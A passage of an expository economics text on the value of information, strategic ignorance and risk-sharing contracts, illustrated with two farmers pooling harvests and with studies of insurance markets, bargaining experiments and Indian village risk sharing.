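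An insurer may also profit from its customers' uncertainty without deceiving anyone. Gandhi, Samek and Serrano-Padial (2020), in *On Information and the Demand for Insurance*, asked more than 4,000 Americans how much they would pay to insure a product that might fail. Some knew the exact chance of failure, while others knew only a range. The answers affected a real payment of up to $10. People paid more when they knew only a range, and the extra amount was sometimes as large as the expected loss.

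The people who paid the most extra because their information was vague were generally not those who most disliked risk, so some insurance goes to the wrong people. Combining the survey with data on car insurance claims, Gandhi and colleagues estimated that this wastes about 7% of the possible benefit to customers in a competitive market and 40% under a monopoly. Vagueness adds most to what people will pay when the risk is low, so a monopolist would tell high-risk customers their risk and withhold that information from low-risk customers. This assumes that customers infer nothing from not being told. A customer who understood the monopolist's strategy would realise that not being told meant their risk was low, and would pay less.

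### Insurers that don't use what they know

*Pretending Ignorance Is Bliss* (Abrardi, Colombo and Tedeschi, 2025) shows why competition between well-informed insurers may not eliminate their advantage. In its model, two insurers each have a private, imperfect estimate of a customer's risk, and the customer knows less than either. The insurers can make offers that reveal their estimates, or both can make the same offer whatever their estimates are.

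If the two insurers reveal their estimates, the customer can compare their offers and learn more than either insurer knew when it made its own. The insurers have then created the Rothschild and Stiglitz problem of sorting customers by risk, and they respond by selling incomplete cover. If both insurers ignore their estimates, customers with different risks pay the same price, as in an ordinary pool. Everyone can then be fully insured, and the insurers still make a profit.

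The second arrangement can last because a price cut can reveal the insurer's forecast to the customer and lower what she will pay for cover. Otherwise, an insurer that thinks a customer is low-risk should want to undercut its rival. Suppose two companies each offer to cover Ada's possible shortfall of 75 sacks for 42 sacks, and she is willing to pay up to 43.75. One company then cuts its price to 41. If Ada concludes that it has a forecast of heads that is right 55% of the time, going uninsured is now worth about 60.1 sacks to her, so she will pay at most 39.9 for cover and turns down the offer. The company would have to charge less than 39.9 to win her business, and it will not do so if sharing the market at the old price is more profitable.

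The result depends largely on what customers infer from an unexpected offer, and in some of the model's possible outcomes the insurers do reveal what they know. The model therefore shows that insurers could profitably ignore their data, but not that they will. Abrardi and colleagues point to one market where insurers seem to ignore such data. Companies that sell annuities in the UK, which pay an income for life, know their customers' addresses. An address helps predict how long a customer will live, but Finkelstein and Poterba reported in 2014 that the companies chose not to use it in setting prices.

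## When it pays to be ignorant

Some annuity companies ignore their customers' addresses, even though that information seems useful. A well-known theorem implies that someone making a decision alone can never expect to lose by learning something relevant for free. The theorem doesn't apply to Ada, because she has to make a deal with Bo.

The statistician I. J. Good argued in a three-page note in 1967 that people expect to make better choices if they look at extra evidence first. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to act on a probability based on a lot of evidence rather than one based on a little, if each is correct given its evidence. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had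 published a version of the argument in 1931.

### Good's theorem

Suppose Ada has no neighbour to pool with. She can plant her usual crop, which yields 100 sacks in a wet year and 25 in a dry one, or a hardy crop that yields 64 in any weather. The hardy crop gives her a utility of 8 and the usual one gives her an expected utility of 7.5, so without a forecast she plants the hardy crop.

Now she can hear a free forecast that is right 80% of the time. If it predicts a wet year, the usual crop has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, so she switches. If it predicts a dry year, she stays with the hardy crop and gets 8. Before hearing the forecast, she expects a utility of 8.5. The value of information is how much better off someone expects to be if they learn something before choosing, and here it is 0.5. A forecast that was right only 55% of the time would never change her choice,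 so it would be worth nothing, but it wouldn't harm her either.

The proof is short. Let a stand for an act and e for a possible result of looking. Someone who chooses without looking has to pick one act for all results, while someone who looks can pick the best act for each. So

max over a of Σ P(e) × E(u(a) | e) ≤ Σ P(e) × [max over a of E(u(a) | e)],

where Σ adds up over the possible results. The left side is the expected utility of choosing now, and the right side is the expected utility of looking first. They are equal only if some single act is best whatever the result. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who had given the reason in 1954: "the person is free to ignore the observation."

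The theorem assumes that

- looking costs nothing in money, time or missed opportunities;
- looking does not change anything that the success of an act depends on;
- the person learns exactly which one of several mutually exclusive results has occurred;
- the person maximises expected utility, and wants the same things before and after looking; and
- the person is certain to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act.

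### Exceptions for a person alone

Some philosophers think even a lone decision-maker can have reason not to look at evidence. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock with a single hand, which points in one of 60 directions numbered 0 to 59. A glance shows the hand's position only to within one place. If it points at 53, the glance rules out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of these three are even, so an even number seems two-thirds likely, although the actual number is odd. The reverse happens whenever the hand points at an even number.

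Suppose a bet on odd and a bet on even each cost 60 cents and pay $1. Someone who has not looked gives each bet a 50% chance and buys neither, while someone who looks buys the losing bet every time.

This works only if people cannot tell exactly what a glance has taught them. Anyone who knew that the remaining possibilities were 52, 53 and 54 could work out that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow accept that philosophers disagree about whether perception is limited in this way. They object that "look before you leap" is supposed to be obvious and should not depend on how that disagreement is resolved.

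Their other example involves a lottery with 100 equally likely numbers. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The same people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The two choices differ only if the number is above 11, when both options pay nothing in the first choice and $1 million in the second. Someone who learned that the number was 11 or lower would therefore see no difference between the two choices and have to go against one of their original preferences, so in that choice they would rather not know. This pattern of preferences violates expected utility theory, but some decision theorists think it is reasonable.

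Ahmed and Salow instead advise making your act depend on the true answer to a question whenever you can do so for free. You don't need to learn the answer yourself, since you could program a computer to choose a bet based on a fact you never see. The farmers' contract similarly makes the payment depend on a coin that neither farmer has seen when they sign.

Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that someone who is unsure how they will respond to new evidence may be rationally required to turn it down, even if it is free and relevant.

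### When the other party knows that you know

None of these exceptions applies to Ada, because she sees the coin clearly, updates correctly and maximises expected utility. She learns the same fact whether or not Bo notices, but compared with honest pooling, peeking raises her expected utility by 1.047 if he suspects nothing and lowers it by 0.406 if he sees her peek and refuses to sign.

Good's theorem does not apply to Ada because looking can change whether Bo signs, which her success depends on. She can ignore what she saw, but Bo has no reason to believe she will.

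The risk that Bo will catch her before he signs may not deter her from peeking. She gains from it unless the chance of being caught is above about 0.72, the same threshold as when he had to prove in court that she had looked.

Knowledge can also hurt the person who has it when nobody can walk away. Wheeler describes a game by the economist Martin Osborne. In a version with simple numbers, the first player can be cautious and get 1 for certain, or be trusting and get 2 if the second player plays fair and 0 otherwise. The second player has one fair move and two unfair ones. A coin toss decides which unfair move pays, and the other pays nothing.

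| Second player's move | Payoff if the first player is trusting | Payoff if the first player is cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 2 | 0.5 |
| Unfair, and right about the coin | 3 | 0.75 |
| Unfair, and wrong about the coin | 0 | 0 |

If neither player has seen the coin, playing unfairly gives the second player an average of 1.5 against a trusting partner and 0.375 against a cautious one. Playing fair is better in both cases. The first player can work this out and therefore trusts the second, so each gets 2.

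Suppose the second player can see the coin, and the first player knows this. The right unfair move is then always better for the second player than the fair one. The first player expects it and plays cautiously, so the second player ends up with 0.75 instead of 2. She would gladly promise to play fair, but the promise is worthless unless something binds her to it, as not seeing the coin did before.

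### Neyman's objection

Examples like Osborne's compare two games, one in which everyone knows that a player is ignorant and another in which everyone knows that she is informed. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected that this comparison changes both what the player knows and what the others know about her. He argued that both situations should be part of one larger game, in which the others have incomplete information. If only one player's information then improves, she cannot be worse off in equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies.

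Ada's case shows why. Bo thinks there is a probability q that she has looked, and he chooses his terms based on q. The table uses the terms from the earlier discussion of his suspicion.

| Bo's suspicion, q | What Bo will sign | Ada's expected utility if she has not looked | Ada's expected utility if she has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Full pooling | 7.906 | 8.953 |
| 0.6 | Ada pays 6 on heads, Bo pays 4 on tails | 7.54 | 7.69 |
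| 0.8 | Nothing | 7.5 | 7.5 |

At any given level of suspicion, looking either helps Ada or makes no difference. A rise in q harms her whether or not she has looked. Strictly speaking, then, Ada benefits from Bo's confidence that she is ignorant, rather than from being ignorant.

Outsiders can therefore use information to manipulate other people's games. In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (1990), Kamien, Tauman and Zamir studied an outsider, the "maven", who knows something relevant to the players. They asked which outcomes the maven could make the only equilibrium by passing on information, and they derived a formula for what that information is worth. A neighbour who has seen the farmers' coin could manipulate their deal in this way. Telling Ada in secret would help her at Bo's expense, while telling her in front of Bo would make them both lose the deal.

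Knowing more does not always hurt players. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003) point out in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, having more information never lowers a player's equilibrium payoff. Such players have no joint benefit to lose. In *Positive Value of Information in Games*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2002) identified a class of games in which more information benefits everyone. The farmers are between these extremes because they have a surplus to share, but each would like to take advantage of the other.

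### Ignorance as a bargaining tool

Strategic ignorance means choosing not to learn something because others will treat you better for not knowing it. The idea owes much to the economist Thomas Schelling. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) notes that he explained in 1956 how a bargainer could gain by giving up freedom of choice. Ribbonfarm's *Cooperative Ignorance* (2015) repeats two examples from the philosopher David Velleman, who mostly followed Schelling. A union leader whose members will not approve a pay cut is in a strong position, and so is an ambassador who cannot reach the head of state for new instructions. Because these negotiators can't give way, the other side has to.

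The union leader may know everything and still be unable to change position. A pedestrian who stares at the ground while walking down a busy street is a closer example of strategic ignorance, because he can't see a collision coming and anyone who can has to step aside. Schelling added that ignorance helps only if it is "recognized and taken into account by an opponent", so the pedestrian gains nothing if the person coming the other way is also looking at the ground.

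Kessler (1998) applied the idea to contracts in *The Value of Ignorance*. In her model, an agent can gather private information before someone offers a contract, but may fail to learn anything. She found that when there are two possible states of the world, the agent benefits from this chance of staying ignorant. The agent is never perfectly informed in equilibrium, even if the last bit of information is free.

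Suppose a customer values a repair at $25,000. The repair will cost a builder either $10,000 or $20,000, with equal probability, depending on the state of the foundations. The builder inspects the foundations, and the customer then makes a single offer.

If the inspection always reveals the cost, the customer's best offer is $10,000. The builder accepts half the time and earns nothing, while the customer gains $7,500 on average. The builder would always accept $20,000, but the customer would then gain only $5,000 on average.

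Suppose instead that the customer knows the inspection fails to reveal the cost a quarter of the time. A builder who has learned nothing expects a cost of $15,000 and will accept that price. The customer now gains $6,250 on average by offering $15,000 and $5,625 by offering $10,000, so the customer raises the offer to $15,000. The builder makes $5,000 after learning that the job is cheap, which happens three-eighths of the time, so the average profit is $1,875. If the builder never learned the cost, the customer would still offer $15,000, but the builder would only break even on average. The builder therefore does best by usually learning the cost while the customer believes that the builder sometimes doesn't.

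It matters that the customer knows how good the inspection is. A builder whose inspection had failed could secretly inspect again, turn down the expensive jobs and gain another $2,500 on average. A customer who expected this would go back to offering $10,000. *Contracts with endogenous information* (Szalay, 2008) studies agents who gather information secretly and finds that its value to them is always positive. This fits Neyman's argument, because the other side cannot respond to information gathering it does not see.

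### Testing Schelling's idea

Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011) ran an experiment to test whether ignorance helps real bargainers. They described it in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* and later published it as *Strategic ignorance in ultimatum bargaining* (2013). They recruited 592 people in Cologne and paired them at random. In each pair, a proposer offered one of two options, and a responder accepted or rejected it. If the responder rejected it, neither got anything.

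Option A gave the proposer €6 and option B gave the proposer €4. A random draw decided how much each option gave the responder. In half the cases, A gave the responder €5 and B gave €1, so both people preferred A. In the other half, A gave the responder €1 and B gave €5, so their interests conflicted. The responder always knew which case it was. The experiment varied whether the proposer knew, and whether this was the proposer's own choice.

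The table covers only cases of conflict. Responders stated in advance whether they would accept each option, so Conrads and Irlenbusch knew whether a responder would have accepted A even when the proposer offered B.

| What the proposer knew | Proposers who offered A | Responders who would accept A |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the case automatically | 56% | 69% |
| Had no way to know | 94% | 94% |
| Chose to find out | 9% | 40% |
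| Chose not to find out | 100% | 58% |
| Tried to find out and succeeded | 15% | 40% |
| Did not know, by choice or through bad luck | 90% | 68% |

The last two rows come from a version in which an attempt to find out worked only half the time, so responders who met an ignorant proposer could not tell whether the proposer had tried.

Proposers who could not know the case earned more than those who knew it automatically, averaging €5.69 against €5.19. Deliberate ignorance worked less well. When responders could see that the proposer had chosen not to find out, acceptance rose from 40% to 58%, but the rise was not statistically clear with so few people, and earnings did not differ significantly. When the reason for the ignorance was uncertain, ignorant proposers earned significantly more than informed ones, €5.20 against €4.83.

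A proposer who openly chose ignorance would have earned slightly less than one who found out and acted fairly. With the acceptance rates in the table, offering A without finding out earns 58% of €6, or €3.50, when interests conflict and €6 when they don't, for an average of €4.75. Finding out, and offering B when interests conflict, earns an average of €5. Still, about a quarter of proposers chose ignorance when responders would see whether they knew. Only 12% did so when responders would not be told, which suggests that many considered the responder's reaction and not just their own conscience.

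This experiment supports Schelling, but the reason differs from the one in the farmers' case. Responders couldn't make money by rejecting an offer, so one who cared only about money would have accepted every offer, whatever the proposer knew. Responders turned down €1 to punish proposers who seemed mean, and they treated ignorance as an excuse. Bo, by contrast, turns Ada down to avoid losing 37.5 sacks.

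Conrads and Irlenbusch also review earlier experiments, whose results were mixed. Roth and Murnighan found in 1982 that informed negotiators tended to exploit uninformed ones. In a 2010 experiment by Poulsen and Roos, two players each claimed part of a sum of money, and the second could choose whether to see the first player's claim. A second player who sees a large claim can only accept what is left or get nothing, so a first player who expects the second to look can claim a large share. Over repeated rounds, more second players declined to look, and the pairs split the money more evenly.

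### Showing that you do not know

In the Cologne experiment, a computer accurately showed responders whether the proposer knew the case, except in one version that kept this hidden. Ada has no similar way to prove that she hasn't looked. Bo has little reason to believe her promise not to look, because whenever he believed it, she would gain by secretly breaking it. A promise from Bo would be no more credible.

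If a secret look takes some effort, the farmers may still sometimes make a deal. Suppose looking lowers Ada's utility by k units, full pooling is the only deal on offer, and Bo signs with probability s. Ada gains from looking if 1.047s is more than k. If k is above 1.047, she never looks, and Bo can safely sign. If k is lower, Bo can't always sign, because Ada would then always look. He also can't always refuse, because Ada would then never look and he would do better to sign. In equilibrium, Ada looks about 28% of the time, which makes Bo indifferent between signing and refusing, and Bo signs with probability k/1.047, which makes Ada indifferent between looking and not looking.

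| Cost of a secret look, k | How often Bo signs | Ada's expected utility | Bo's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.047 | Always | 7.906 | 7.906 |
| 0.8 | 76% | 7.810 | 7.5 |
| 0.4 | 38% | 7.655 | 7.5 |
| 0 | Never | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Ada loses as looking gets easier, even though she is the one who can look. Lagerlöf and Schottmüller found something similar in *Facilitating Consumer Learning in Insurance Markets*, which considers a monopoly insurer whose customers can pay to learn their own accident risk in secret. Lowering the cost of learning can leave both the customer and the insurer worse off if it persuades the customer to learn their risk when they otherwise would not have. The customer then pays that cost, and the insurer may respond with contracts that distort the cover more, as in other cases of adverse selection.

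Ada could avoid this problem if a neighbour kept the coin in a locked box until both farmers had signed. But she should agree the terms with Bo before she pays the neighbour. If Bo can set the terms afterwards, he can offer her barely more than her certainty equivalent of 56.25 sacks, which would not cover the neighbour's fee. Expecting this, she would not pay for the box, and the farmers would lose a surplus of 12.5 sacks because of a small fee.

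*Cost over Content* (Madarász and Pycia, 2025) proves a general result of this kind for buyers who already have private information and can choose what a seller learns before setting the price. In equilibrium, these buyers always pick the cheapest option, whatever it reveals. To see why, suppose some buyers paid extra for a certificate. The seller could charge every certificate holder at least as much as the least eager of them would pay. That buyer would recover none of the certificate's cost, and so would not buy it.

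### Contracts that give nobody a reason to look

The farmers can make a secret look less tempting by agreeing on a smaller transfer, instead of guarding the coin. If the lucky farmer gives the other t sacks, a secret look lets Ada avoid giving them up on heads, which is worth ½ × (10 − √(100 − t)) to her. This is 1.047 for full pooling but only 0.257 for a transfer of 10 sacks, which still provides about half the benefit of full pooling. If looking lowers a farmer's utility by 0.3, for example, the farmers can safely agree on a transfer of up to 11.6 sacks. With the 11.6-sack transfer, each has an expected utility of about 7.727, and neither has a reason to look.

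The economists Tri Vi Dang, Gary Gorton and Bengt Holmström used this idea to explain why so much finance takes the form of debt. A debt pays a fixed amount unless the borrower can't afford it, so a lender usually has little to learn from investigating the borrower.

Suppose Ada wants to raise 40 sacks now by selling a merchant a claim on her next harvest, which is equally likely to be 100 sacks or 25. She could sell 64% of the harvest, which would pay the merchant 64 sacks or 16. Or she could promise to repay 55 sacks, which would pay 55 after a good harvest and all 25 after a bad one. Both claims pay 40 on average. A merchant who learned in advance that the harvest would be bad could refuse to buy the share and avoid losing 24 sacks. Since the harvest is bad half the time, the information is worth 12 sacks. With the debt, the merchant would avoid losing only 15 sacks, so the information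 is worth 7.5. If investigating costs 10 sacks, the merchant will investigate before buying the share but not the debt. Dang, Gorton and Holmström showed that, among claims with the same average payment, debt gives people the least reason to investigate.

A smaller debt can remove the merchant's reason to look. If Ada promises to repay only 25 sacks, she can pay in full after either harvest, so the merchant would learn nothing useful by looking.

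But this protection can disappear when bad news arrives. Suppose everyone hears that a bad harvest would now be only 5 sacks. The debt of 25 would then pay either 25 or 5, and a merchant who bought it for its average payment of 15 could save 10 sacks half the time by investigating first, so the information, which used to be worth nothing, is now worth 5 sacks. Each buyer has to worry that the seller has already investigated, and a merchant who can't investigate may stop buying. Dang, Gorton and Holmström argue that financial crises can begin this way, when people who had been trading debt without investigating it suddenly have a reason to.

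## Committing before the outcome is known

Signing early makes news about the outcome useless to the farmers, just as news about the harvest is useless to a merchant who holds a safe debt. Once Ada and Bo have signed the pool, what each owes depends only on how the coin lands. Ada will end up with 62.5 sacks even if she peeks at the coin or hears a forecast, so Bo no longer has to care what she knows.

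A risk-sharing deal works only if both farmers sign before either learns the outcome and something makes the lucky one pay afterwards. A court can enforce the payment, but it can't help if Ada learns the outcome before they sign, because Bo won't sign.

A right to cancel can make an early contract work like one signed late. Suppose the farmers sign in spring, but either may withdraw at no charge until the harvest. If Ada sees in summer that the coin has landed heads, she withdraws. The participation constraint therefore has to hold at the last moment when a party can still withdraw, which may be long after signing. Courts sometimes release a party even without a right to cancel. In the English case of *Krell v Henry*, a man had rented rooms to watch a coronation procession, and the court excused him from paying the rest of the rent after the procession was postponed. A court that excused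 Ada whenever the coin landed heads would leave Bo with no insurance.

Holmstrom and Myerson compared six notions of efficiency, which differ in the point at which welfare is measured and in whether people must have an incentive to reveal their private information. They described an efficient rule that everyone might vote to abandon after learning their private information. A contract that stops one party from leaving does not prevent this, because all the parties can agree to cancel it. Holmstrom and Myerson called a rule durable if it can resist unanimous rejection, and showed that efficient durable rules exist. The farmers don't have this problem, because after the toss one of them always wants to keep the pool.

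### Selling a horse after learning its value

Trade between a buyer and a seller shows more generally what people lose by waiting. Suppose Ada owns a horse that Bo might buy. The horse is worth between $0 and $100 to each of them, with every amount equally likely and the two values independent. Each knows only their own value, and neither minds risk. If the horse changed hands whenever Bo valued it more, their average combined gain would be $16.67, counting cases with no sale as zero.

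A buyer and a seller may each know what a good is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other, so neither can be sure who values it more. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no bargaining procedure can then ensure that the good always goes to whoever values it more, if both sides may stay out after learning their own values and nobody subsidises them. Each side can gain by misstating its value, and the payments needed to make honesty worthwhile exceed, on average, the gains from trade.

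A Bo who values the horse at $60 could behave as if it were worth only $59 to him. He would then get the horse 59% of the time, on the same terms as a Bo who really values it at $59, but it would be worth $1 more to him each time. He will therefore act on his true value only if he expects at least 59 cents more profit than the other Bo. Adding up these steps from zero shows that a Bo who values the horse at b dollars must expect a profit of at least b²/200. By the same reasoning, an Ada who values it at a dollars must expect at least (100 − a)²/200.

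Averaged over all possible values, each of these amounts is $16.67. The two traders need $33.33 between them, but the trade creates only half of that, so an outsider would have to put in the other $16.67.

Without a subsidy, the best they can do is to trade only when Bo values the horse at least $25 more than Ada does. A game studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson achieves this. Both write down a price at the same time, and if Bo's is higher, he buys the horse at the midpoint. Ada writes two-thirds of her value plus $25, and Bo writes two-thirds of his plus $8.33. If the horse is worth $50 to her and $60 to him, she writes $58.33 and he writes $48.33, so they don't trade and miss a gain of $10. Their combined gain averages $14.06, or 84% of the possible gain.

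The theorem applies only when the seller's and buyer's values could fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges. In a counterexample from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer. If they trade at a price of 2 whenever both are willing, they never miss a worthwhile sale. The theorem also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however much they have. Garratt and Pycia (2014) dropped this assumption in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* and found that efficient trade is sometimes possible.

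### Signing before anyone knows the value

Now suppose Ada and Bo agree in winter, before either knows how much ploughing there will be and so what the horse will be worth. Each then needs to gain only on average. The economists d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already shown that an efficient scheme can work without a subsidy if it doesn't have to guarantee each person a gain at every value they might turn out to have.

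With these numbers, their method leads to the following contract. In spring, Ada announces her value a, and Bo announces his value b. Bo gets the horse if his value is higher. Whether he gets it or not, he pays Ada

$25 + (b² − a²) / 200.

Bo has no reason to lie. Each extra dollar he announces raises his chance of getting the horse by one percentage point, which is worth 60 cents to him if he values the horse at $60. The extra dollar also raises his payment, by about 30 cents when his announcement is $30 and by 90 cents when it is $90, so he does best by announcing $60. The same reasoning applies to Ada. The horse always goes to whoever values it more, and each farmer can expect to gain $8.33, half of the total gain.

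Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that people who already know their own values may expect to lose in such schemes. Under this contract, Bo's expected profit once he knows his value b is b²/200 − 8.33. If the horse is worth $20 to him, he expects to lose $6.33. He would like to withdraw whenever his value is below about $41, and Ada would like to withdraw whenever hers is above about $59. If the contract lets them withdraw, they are back to the bargaining problem of the previous example.

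Crawford draws the same contrast for contracts in general. People who agree on the rules before they receive their private information can reach the best outcome that honest reporting allows. People who already have it may achieve less, because what they propose while bargaining can reveal what they know. Crawford found at least one set of bargaining rules that avoids this extra loss. Those rules would not help Bo, because once Ada has seen heads, she has no reason to bargain with him.

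The horse traders lose about a sixth of their possible gain by waiting, while the farmers lose all of theirs. Many horse sales still happen because a horse can be worth more to Bo than to Ada even when both know exactly what it is worth.

### Keeping a promise without a court

Without a court, or a neighbour to hold the grain, the farmers may still be able to rely on needing each other again.

Suppose they toss the coin every year and eat each harvest before the next. Each cares less about next year's utility than about this year's, and the discount factor δ measures how much less. If δ is 0.9, a unit of utility next year is worth 0.9 units today, and one the year after is worth 0.81. A farmer may also discount the future because the arrangement might end. If a perfectly patient Ada thinks there is a 10% chance each year that Bo will sell his farm, her δ is 0.9.

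The farmers agree that if the lucky one ever refuses to pay, they will never pool again. Paying after a good harvest costs Ada 2.094 of utility, but it preserves a pool that is worth 0.406 to her in each future year. So she pays if

0.406 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) ≥ 2.094.

The sum in brackets equals δ / (1 − δ), which must be at least 5.16, so δ must be at least 0.84. With a lower δ, the lucky farmer takes the grain and leaves the pool.

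Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, derived the general condition, from which the same threshold follows:

δ ≥ (10 − 7.906) / (10 − 7.5).

The numerator is the utility a farmer loses by paying today. The denominator is the difference between the utility of keeping a good harvest and the utility the farmer can expect on their own in an ordinary year.

Less patient farmers can make smaller transfers. Giving up the first sack lowers the lucky farmer's utility by 0.05 today and brings an average gain of 0.025 in each later year, so some pooling is possible whenever δ is above two-thirds. At δ = 0.75, for example, the most the lucky farmer will give up is just under 17 sacks, which still provides nearly three-quarters of the benefit of full pooling.

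Farmers can keep the promise more easily when they would be worse off alone. If a bad harvest yielded nothing instead of 25 sacks, full pooling would leave each farmer with 50, and the threshold would fall from 0.84 to 0.59. Outside help can damage the arrangement. Suppose a government relief scheme raised the expected utility of a farmer with no partner from 7.5 to 7.7. Pooling would still provide more, but the threshold would rise to 0.91, and farmers with a δ of 0.85 or 0.9 could no longer sustain full pooling.

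Repetition works only because neither farmer can see far ahead. When Ada decides whether to pay, she knows that this year's coin has landed heads, but she pays because she does not know how later coins will land. If she also knew that next year's coin would land heads, she would face two payments before the pool could help her, and would pay only if δ² were at least 0.84, or δ at least 0.92. If she could foresee five good years in a row, counting this one, δ would have to be at least 0.97. A farmer who could foresee every harvest would leave as soon as the remaining payments outweighed the remaining help.

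A similar problem arises when the farmers know which year will be the last. The lucky farmer has no reason to pay in that year, so the threat of losing the pool gives no reason to pay in the year before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the promise fails from the start. A penalty that does not depend on future pooling, such as disgrace in the village, can prevent this.

### Terms that change with the past

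The farmers' harvests can only be good or bad. If they could also be middling, a fixed payment for each kind of year would not generally be the best arrangement.

Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, worked out the best wage contract when either side can leave for the market at any time. In their model, the firm doesn't mind risk, the worker does, and the market wage goes up and down. For each market wage, there is a range of contract wages at which neither side would leave. The best contract keeps last year's wage if it is inside the current range, and otherwise moves it just far enough to get back in. If this year's range is $90 to $105, a worker who earned $95 last year still earns $95, while one who earned $85 gets a raise to $90.

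The same rule works for neighbours who share risks. They keep their shares fixed until someone would rather leave, and then improve that person's share by just enough to make them stay. The new shares last until somebody else is about to leave. A household that gives up a lot this year therefore gets better terms in later years, much as if it had made a loan. Villagers' actual arrangements often combine insurance and credit in this way. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) describes loans with no written records or collateral. Both sides understand that the borrower may repay late, or not at all, if times are bad.

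Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, found that under the best arrangement, people eventually share risk completely if they are patient enough, but never do otherwise.

### Evidence from villages

Ligon and colleagues tested the theory on three farming villages in southern India, using six years of records on 106 households from a survey that ran from 1975 to 1984. If the villagers pooled their risks fully, a household's spending would depend on the village's total and not on its own income. Earlier research on the same villages had found that own income still mattered. Studies of rural communities in Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Thailand, Nigeria, the Philippines and Pakistan had also rejected full pooling.

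Ligon and colleagues compared four explanations of what each household consumed. The table gives a score for each, and scores closer to zero mean a better fit.

| Village | No sharing | Full pooling | People may leave; fixed payments | People may leave; payments depend on the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurepalle | −207.0 | −95.0 | −65.1 | −64.1 |
| Shirapur | −197.7 | −76.4 | −70.2 | −63.2 |
| Kanzara | −153.5 | −30.6 | −13.2 | −6.3 |

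Full pooling fits the records much better than no sharing, and allowing people to leave improves the fit further. Some improvement was certain, because the models that let people leave have more numbers to adjust. Their plausible estimates of risk aversion are better evidence for them. The full-pooling model fit the records only with a relative risk aversion of 0.01 in one village and 26.6 in another. The models that let people leave, fitted in the same way, gave values between 1.4 and 1.6 in all three villages.

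Ligon and colleagues estimated discount factors between 0.70 and 0.95, depending on the village and how they fitted the model. Some of these estimates are below the farmers' threshold of 0.84 and others above it, although the actual threshold in each village depends on how much its harvests vary. The model explained well how a household's spending responded to changes in its income. It explained differences between households less well, since wealthier ones spent less than it predicted.

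Savings may be part of the reason. The villages' recorded income was between 1.2 and 2.9 times their recorded spending, so either the villagers saved a lot or the figures were wrong. Ligon and colleagues scaled incomes down to match spending and left savings out of the model. Savings could make risk-sharing harder to sustain, because a household with a full granary can more easily do without its neighbours, or easier, because the household can hand over some of the grain as a guarantee.

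### Paying in advance

With that kind of guarantee, a deal can hold even if the parties are less patient. In *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Prepayment*, Karaivanov (2026) studies an insurer that can hold some of its customers' money before anyone knows what they will earn. A customer who has a good year and walks away loses the deposit.

Suppose a neighbour takes the first 25 sacks of each farmer's harvest before anyone knows how big it will be. Even after a bad harvest, each farmer can provide that much. A lucky farmer who breaks the agreement now keeps only 75 sacks, worth 8.660 in utility. The threshold becomes

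δ ≥ (8.660 − 7.906) / (8.660 − 7.5) = 0.65,

down from 0.84. With a deposit of 37.5 sacks, the farmers would need no patience at all.

Deposits don't help if the neighbour has to take Ada's word for how much she has grown, because she can report a bad harvest, recover her deposit and collect a payment as well. Karaivanov proves that prepayment is useless when customers can hide their income, even if they can't leave. He applies this to smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money automatically. They can enforce payment but still need a reliable source of information about how much each person owes.

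Early commitment therefore works only if everyone can eventually see the outcome. Ada's private knowledge does no harm if both farmers will see the same thing at harvest, but the deal can still fail if the other farmer never finds out what she knows.

### Insurance that lasts for years

Insurance customers learn about their own risks as they get older, and many can leave if their risk turns out to be low. For example, a health insurer might have customers who will cost an average of $1,000 each this year. By next year, half of them will have developed a chronic illness and will cost $3,500 each, while the rest will cost $500 each. Nobody yet knows who will fall ill.

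If customers buy insurance one year at a time, those who become sick will have to pay $3,500 for next year's policy, because this year's covers only their medical bills and not the risk of becoming expensive to insure. A two-year contract could cover the insurer's costs by charging everyone $1,000 this year and $2,000 next year. But the healthy customers will then leave next year for a rival that charges $500, just as Ada withdraws when she sees heads, and the insurer will lose $1,500 on each sick customer who stays.

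The insurer can solve this by charging $2,500 this year and $500 next year. The total is still $3,000, but nobody can find a better price next year, so nobody leaves. Customers have in effect paid their deposit. If they can't afford $2,500, they can buy less protection. For example, an extra $600 this year would reduce next year's price for the sick from $3,500 to $2,300.

Jia and Wu review the theory and evidence on such contracts in *Insurer Commitment and Dynamic Pricing Pattern*. Contracts that bind both sides are rare, because the law in most markets lets customers cancel at any time. Contracts that bind only the insurer are common, such as ten-year life insurance and health policies with a guaranteed right to renew. In a 2003 study of life insurance, Hendel and Lizzeri predicted that these contracts would charge more than the fair price at first and less later, so that customers who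 stayed healthy had a reason to stay.

The evidence mostly fits. Jia and Wu list seven earlier studies of insurance in which the insurer had committed itself, and six found high prices at the start. The four studies without such a commitment, all of car insurance, found low prices at the start and high prices later. Different kinds of insurance vary in many other ways, so they also compared two products from a single company. Accident insurance for borrowers, which the insurer could not withdraw, initially cost more than the fair price, while group critical illness insurance, which came with no such promise, initially cost less.

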